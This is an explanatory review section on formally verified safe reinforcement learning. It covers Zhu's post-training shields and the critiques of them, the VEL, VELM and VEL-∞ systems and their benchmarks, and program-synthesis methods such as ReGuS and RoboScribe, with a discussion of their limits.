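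### Criticism from later work

Anderson and colleagues objected that methods like Zhu's build the shield only after training, so they offer no protection while the network is learning. This matters when training happens on a real machine. In their tests, DDPG, the algorithm Zhu and colleagues had used to train their networks, broke the safety rules during training on eight of ten benchmarks. On a car-racing task, it broke them nearly 5,000 times per training run.

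Their system, REVEL, uses almost the same rule for overriding the network, but it starts with a hand-built shield and updates it as the network learns. In each round, REVEL trains the network with the current shield in place, then looks for a new verified program that imitates the trained network and shield combined. REVEL did better than a fixed shield on four of the ten benchmarks, and by a wide margin on two. The fixed-shield system was REVEL without the updates, so this wasn't a direct test of the 2019 tool. Repeated verification is also slow. On eight of the benchmarks, REVEL spent between 74% and 97% of its time updating the shield.

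Xiong and Jagannathan, who both co-wrote the 2019 paper, challenged it more directly in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They ran the 2019 tool on 20 systems with linear equations and random disturbances, and on 13 of them it found no verified controller within an hour. Their new method was much faster, and it verified a system with 896 variables in about 49 minutes on average.

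That figure overstates the improvement. The 896-variable system is 32 slightly altered copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, and Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that they could have verified the copies separately. Their method also works only on linear systems, or linear approximations of other systems, and the tests covered 500 or 1,000 steps. The 2019 method can handle polynomial equations and has no time limit. Still, 13 failures out of 20 is a poor result on systems with simpler equations than the Duffing oscillator's.

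Xiong and Jagannathan also questioned whether a safe program should imitate the network. They trained one network only to keep a pendulum safe and made 50 linear controllers that imitated it. The 2019 tool verified 35 of them. When they trained another network with an extra reward for keeping the pendulum moving, the tool verified none of its 50 imitators. The experiment apparently tested each linear formula on its own, so a program with several branches might have done better. But imitating a network rewarded for speed as well as safety is a poor way to find a safe controller, and most useful machines have to do more than avoid accidents. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore designed their shield's controllers independently of the network, using standard methods from control theory for keeping a system stable.

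## Verification during training at Rutgers

Zhu and colleagues could build the 2019 shield only after training, and only with the equations of motion. At Rutgers, Yuning Wang and Zhu put the verifier inside the training loop. They then extended the idea to environments with unknown equations and, separately, to tasks that never end.

### Checking afterwards or throughout

Training a controller first and checking it afterwards lets the engineer use any network and training algorithm, without limiting the controller to forms that a verifier can handle. It also requires one proof instead of many. As verification tools improve, engineers may be able to prove an old controller safe without retraining it.

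Zhu objects that a failed check at the end of training gives little idea how to repair the controller. The controller may not need repair, since the check may have failed only because the tool was too imprecise. Checking throughout training lets the learner respond to both problems. It also makes protection possible while the agent is still learning, when it is most likely to make a serious mistake.

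ART, which Zhu built in 2020 with Lin, Samanta and Jagannathan, was an early version of this idea. During training, it repeatedly splits a network's possible inputs into smaller groups, choosing splits that help the proof. According to the abstract in NSF's public repository, ART enforced safety properties on networks for aircraft collision avoidance without losing much accuracy. However, ART checks only the network, not the movement of a machine under its control.

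### VEL: training against the verifier

VEL does check the machine and controller together. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, illustrate it with an oscillator that has two variables, x and y. It starts near (−0.5, 0.5) and has 120 steps to get both variables within 0.05 of zero, without entering a small forbidden rectangle on the way. A learned program does this with one test and two formulas:

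- If 28.33x + 4.23y + 4.16 ≥ 0, return 6.79x − 8.56y + 0.35.
- Otherwise, return 11.01x − 13.50y + 8.71.

At the start, the left side of the test is about −7.9, so the second formula applies and steers the system around the rectangle. Near zero, the left side is about 4.2, so the first formula applies instead.

The program reached the target in extensive simulations, but the reachability tool Flow* couldn't prove that it always would. The set of possible states that Flow* computed kept expanding, probably because of the tool's approximations.

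A simplified example shows how such errors build up. Suppose a tool can store only upright squares, and the system rotates every state by 45 degrees at each step. A square with sides of 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright square that contains it has sides of about 1.41. The tool stores this larger square, including corners that the system can't reach, and then rotates it. After two steps the sides are 2, and after 20 steps they are 1,024, although the true set of states never grew. Flow* uses more flexible shapes, built from polynomials with an error margin, but its errors also accumulate.

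Simulation can't find a state that exists only because of the tool's approximations. It can also miss a real unsafe state that the system passes through between two control steps. VEL therefore trains the program on the computed sets instead of on simulated runs. It measures how far any set extends outside the safe states and how far the last set extends outside the target, and the larger number is the violation. If x must end between −0.05 and 0.05 and the last set runs from −0.04 to 0.08, the violation is 0.03. A violation of zero proves that the system stays within the safe states and ends in the target.

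To reduce the violation, VEL adjusts the program's numbers with the same kind of random search as the 2019 method, but scores each version with Flow* instead of simulation.

VEL found a verified program for all 14 of its test tasks. Seven programs passed the first check. The other seven had performed well in simulation but failed verification, and VEL repaired them all, taking between two seconds and just over three minutes for each. This is good evidence that feedback from a verifier is useful, at least for small systems.

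The programs have to be short for this to work. Wang and Zhu also trained neural networks for the same tasks and tested them with two network verifiers. On four tasks, neither verifier produced a proof. On another, one of them ran for over 13,000 seconds, which is too long for a check that has to be repeated during training, and returned sets too imprecise to use.

The search can get stuck before the violation reaches zero, in which case there is no proof. VEL also needs the equations of motion.

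### VELM: exploring an unknown environment

VELM learns the equations as it goes. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records what happens.
2. VELM searches for formulas that predict the next state, using arithmetic, sines and cosines.
3. A neural policy trains inside this learned model, where mistakes do no harm.
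4. VELM builds a simpler controller that imitates the network, and adjusts it until reachability analysis proves it safe in the model.
5. The states covered by that proof become a shield for the next round of exploration.

For a cart balancing a pole, VELM learned that the new position is the old position plus 0.02 times the speed. The formula for the pole's rotation is messier and includes the term 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58), where θ is the pole's angle. This term is almost the same as 0.3 sin θ, the effect of gravity.

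The formulas are never exact, so VELM adds a margin equal to the largest error in its data. The verifier must then allow for every next state within that margin. If the agent later lands outside the predicted range, VELM learns a new model.

The simpler controller is a linear formula with different coefficients at each time step. Each step's formula only has to match the network near the states the machine could be in at that step, so it can be fairly accurate and still easy to verify.

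VELM's guarantee is probabilistic. If the chance of the environment leaving the predicted range is less than δ at each step, the agent is safe through t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For 200 steps, this lower bound is about 82% when δ is one in a thousand and about 98% when δ is one in ten thousand.

Wang and Zhu don't report a value of δ for any of their tests. They assume that enough data will make it small, but the largest error seen so far may not be the largest possible. The first policy also has no shield, because VELM has no model yet. An engineer who can't tolerate a single crash would need some other protection for that first round.

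### How VELM compares with its rivals

Wang and Zhu compared VELM with two other methods for safe training on ten simulated tasks. The closer rival was SPICE, which Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig published in 2023. SPICE learns the environment as a neural network, approximates that network with a linear formula, and computes which actions are safe for the next few steps (five in these tests). VELM's analysis covers the whole task, which matters when one car approaches another, because the car may have to brake well over five steps before a collision would occur.

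VELM took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and its violations were nearly zero after the first policy. It also had fewer violations on every task than the other baseline, MBPPO-Lagrangian, which is designed to limit the average number of violations rather than prevent each one.

| Task | VELM interventions | SPICE interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cart and pole | 12% | 81% |
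| Following a car | 23% | 78% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |

SPICE's shield intervened more often than VELM's on every task except the pendulum. Frequent interventions make it harder for the agent to learn a good policy, and SPICE generally earned much lower rewards. VELM's rewards were close to those of training with no safety measures, except on the molecular network, where its shield overrode nearly half of the agent's actions.

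VELM spent an average of 28% of its running time building shields and 9% learning models. For the molecular network, though, building the shields took 808 seconds and training the network took 302.

The result is impressive, but the tasks suit VELM. Compact formulas seem to describe all ten environments well, but sines and products are poor at describing abrupt changes in motion, such as when a robot hand touches something. SPICE's neural model doesn't depend on finding a compact formula. Wang and Zhu also left out CRABS, a method by Luo and Ma (2021) that aims for zero violations during training, because it completed only about ten training runs a day. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a slower method could have been safer.

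Wang and Zhu use formulas partly because errors build up quickly when a verifier analyses a neural model over many steps. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) weaken this argument in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, where they train controllers for neural models and gradually lengthen the period over which they can prove safety. Their proofs still cover a limited time, but so do VELM's.

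### VEL-∞: tasks that never end

Some useful tasks never end, such as a delivery robot going back and forth between two places. Reachability analysis becomes too imprecise over long periods to verify them. The 2019 method's invariants have no time limit, but they show only that the robot stays safe, which may be true even if it never moves.

Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, divide such a task into short ones. In one example, a car has to drive back and forth between positions A and B. VEL-∞ trains one policy for the trip from A to B and another for the return. It must then prove two things:

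- From every permitted position and speed at A, the first policy reaches a permitted position and speed at B.
- From every permitted position and speed at B, the second policy reaches a permitted position and speed at A.

Each trip ends where the next one can safely begin, so the car can repeat them forever. The permitted states at A work like an inductive invariant, except that the car must be in one of them once per round trip instead of at every step.

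For longer cycles, VEL-∞ narrows the starting states of each subtask to those in which the previous one can end. This makes the next proof easier, because the policy has fewer cases to handle. The last subtask must still end inside the region where the cycle began. If several routes are possible, VEL-∞ picks the one with the shortest cycle, since the agent travels the path leading to the cycle only once.

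In one test, an agent had to visit four rooms in a loop without touching the walls. The neural policy for the last leg hit a wall. VEL-∞ used this policy as a guide to build a time-varying linear controller, like VELM's, and adjusted the controller until the proof succeeded.

VEL-∞ produced verified policies for all eight test tasks and learned in fewer training steps than five other methods on every task but one, which was simply to reach a region and stay there. DiRL, the most similar method, needed about ten times as many steps. But DiRL can't handle endless tasks, so Wang and Zhu had it learn five repetitions of each cycle, which meant learning similar subtasks repeatedly. VEL-∞ also used the equations of motion to adjust and verify its policies. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of the whole method but doesn't isolate the contribution of verification.

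As the number of subtasks for a simulated quadrotor rose from three to six, the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion. This is encouraging because a single policy for the whole task would probably become much harder to train as the task grew.

The three systems make different assumptions:

| System | Equations | Task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEL | known | limited time, or returning to one region forever | every run |
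| VELM | learned | limited time | a probability that depends on the learned model |
| VEL-∞ | known, with limited disturbances | endless cycles | every run |

None of them handles an unknown environment and an endless task together. Wang and Zhu suggest adding learned models and probabilistic analysis to VEL-∞. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues have already combined separately trained policies in environments with unknown dynamics. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), they tested their method on agents that use visual input to navigate large rooms with moving obstacles.

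### Learning the program's structure

VEL adjusts the numbers in a program whose structure has already been chosen. Trying every possible structure is slow because each one needs its own training. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) instead trains a weighted mixture of the possible structures. Training adjusts the weights and the numbers in each structure together, so the better structures gain weight. Unlike the 2019 method, this algorithm needs no trained network to imitate. VEL uses it to produce the first draft of a program.

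Programs can also make exploration easier. *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ReGuS, which searches for programs with loops. In one task, a robot must pick up the trash in a house, and its reward depends on how much it has collected by the end. ReGuS might first find a loop that has the robot search until it reaches one piece of trash. It scores this partial program by the best reward that any completed version earns, then tries putting the loop inside another loop to collect the rest.

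ReGuS solved the task in 1.6 million steps, according to Zhu, compared with 20 million for an earlier program-search method. That is about 12 times fewer, or one order of magnitude, though Zhu calls it "orders of magnitude" fewer. A person also helps ReGuS at the start by supplying actions such as "turn left" and conditions such as "the front is clear".

### What a proof about stacking blocks covers

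RoboScribe (2025), another system by Cui, Zhu and colleagues, learns these actions and conditions from demonstrations. It first trains one neural policy for the whole task. If the policy fails, RoboScribe compares the failed runs with the demonstrations to find a missing subgoal. In a task where a robot must move a block, the failed policy hasn't learned to grasp the block first. RoboScribe learns the condition "the gripper is above the block", then trains one policy to reach that state and another to finish the task. It can split these subtasks again if necessary.

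It also looks for subgoals that recur, and turns them into loops. From demonstrations of stacking, it learned a program that works roughly like this:

1. Start with a base block, and call it the top of the tower.
2. Find any other block with nothing on it.
3. Use a neural skill to put that block on top of the tower. It becomes the new top.
4. Repeat until there are no such blocks left.

The proof uses an invariant: every block is either in the tower or clear (has nothing on it), and the top of the tower is clear. All the blocks are clear at the start, so the invariant holds. Each pass moves one clear block onto the tower, which preserves the invariant. When the loop stops, the only clear block is the top of the tower, so every other block is in the tower.

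This argument works for any number of blocks, even though the program came from a few demonstrations. But it proves only that the plan is correct, assuming that the neural skill always puts the block in the right place and leaves the others where they were. The robot could still fail to carry out the plan, because the gripper could drop a block or knock the tower over, and a tall enough tower would be out of reach.

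Zhu plans to verify each skill separately, with methods like VEL. This is sensible, but verifying the individual skills is still hard. VEL requires equations of motion, and none of its 14 tasks involved gripping an object.

RoboScribe also needs someone to supply demonstrations. Zhu's group has developed several exploration methods that could help an agent collect its own successful runs. The latest is Cago, which Duan, Wang, Qiu and Zhu describe in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026). Cago tracks how far along a demonstration the agent can get, and sets goals just beyond that point. It learned faster than earlier methods on tasks with rare rewards. The paper covers only exploration and offers no safety guarantee. Sending an agent just past the limit of its abilities could be dangerous on a real machine without a shield.

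### Real robots, cameras and large models

Wang and Zhu tested VEL, VELM and VEL-∞ only in simulation. Even the "real environment" in the VELM tests is a simulator. The systems are also small, with seven variables in the molecular network and six in the quadrotor. Each controller receives exact values such as positions and speeds rather than camera images.

Camera input complicates the specification as well as the controller. Manganaris and colleagues explain that formal methods need a way to tell which basic statements, such as "the robot is in the conference room", are true in each state. This is a simple calculation with exact coordinates, but with images another learned system would probably have to decide, and the proof would depend on that system being right. The verifier would also need a model of how the images change as the robot moves, which is much harder to write down than the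 motion of a cart. Still, tests by Delgrange and colleagues show that some formal guarantees are possible with visual input.

Another objection concerns large models. Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which make good use of more data and computing power tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge. Zhu's methods rely on quite a lot of it, including grammars for programs and formulas. RoboScribe reduces this reliance by learning its own concepts, but verification still works best with small, simple controllers.

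Other researchers also want to combine large models with verification, as Zhu does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining foundation models, which are large models trained for many purposes, with reinforcement learning and formal verification. The paper is a research agenda from a conference track for "blue sky ideas", so it doesn't yet show that the combination works on a robot.
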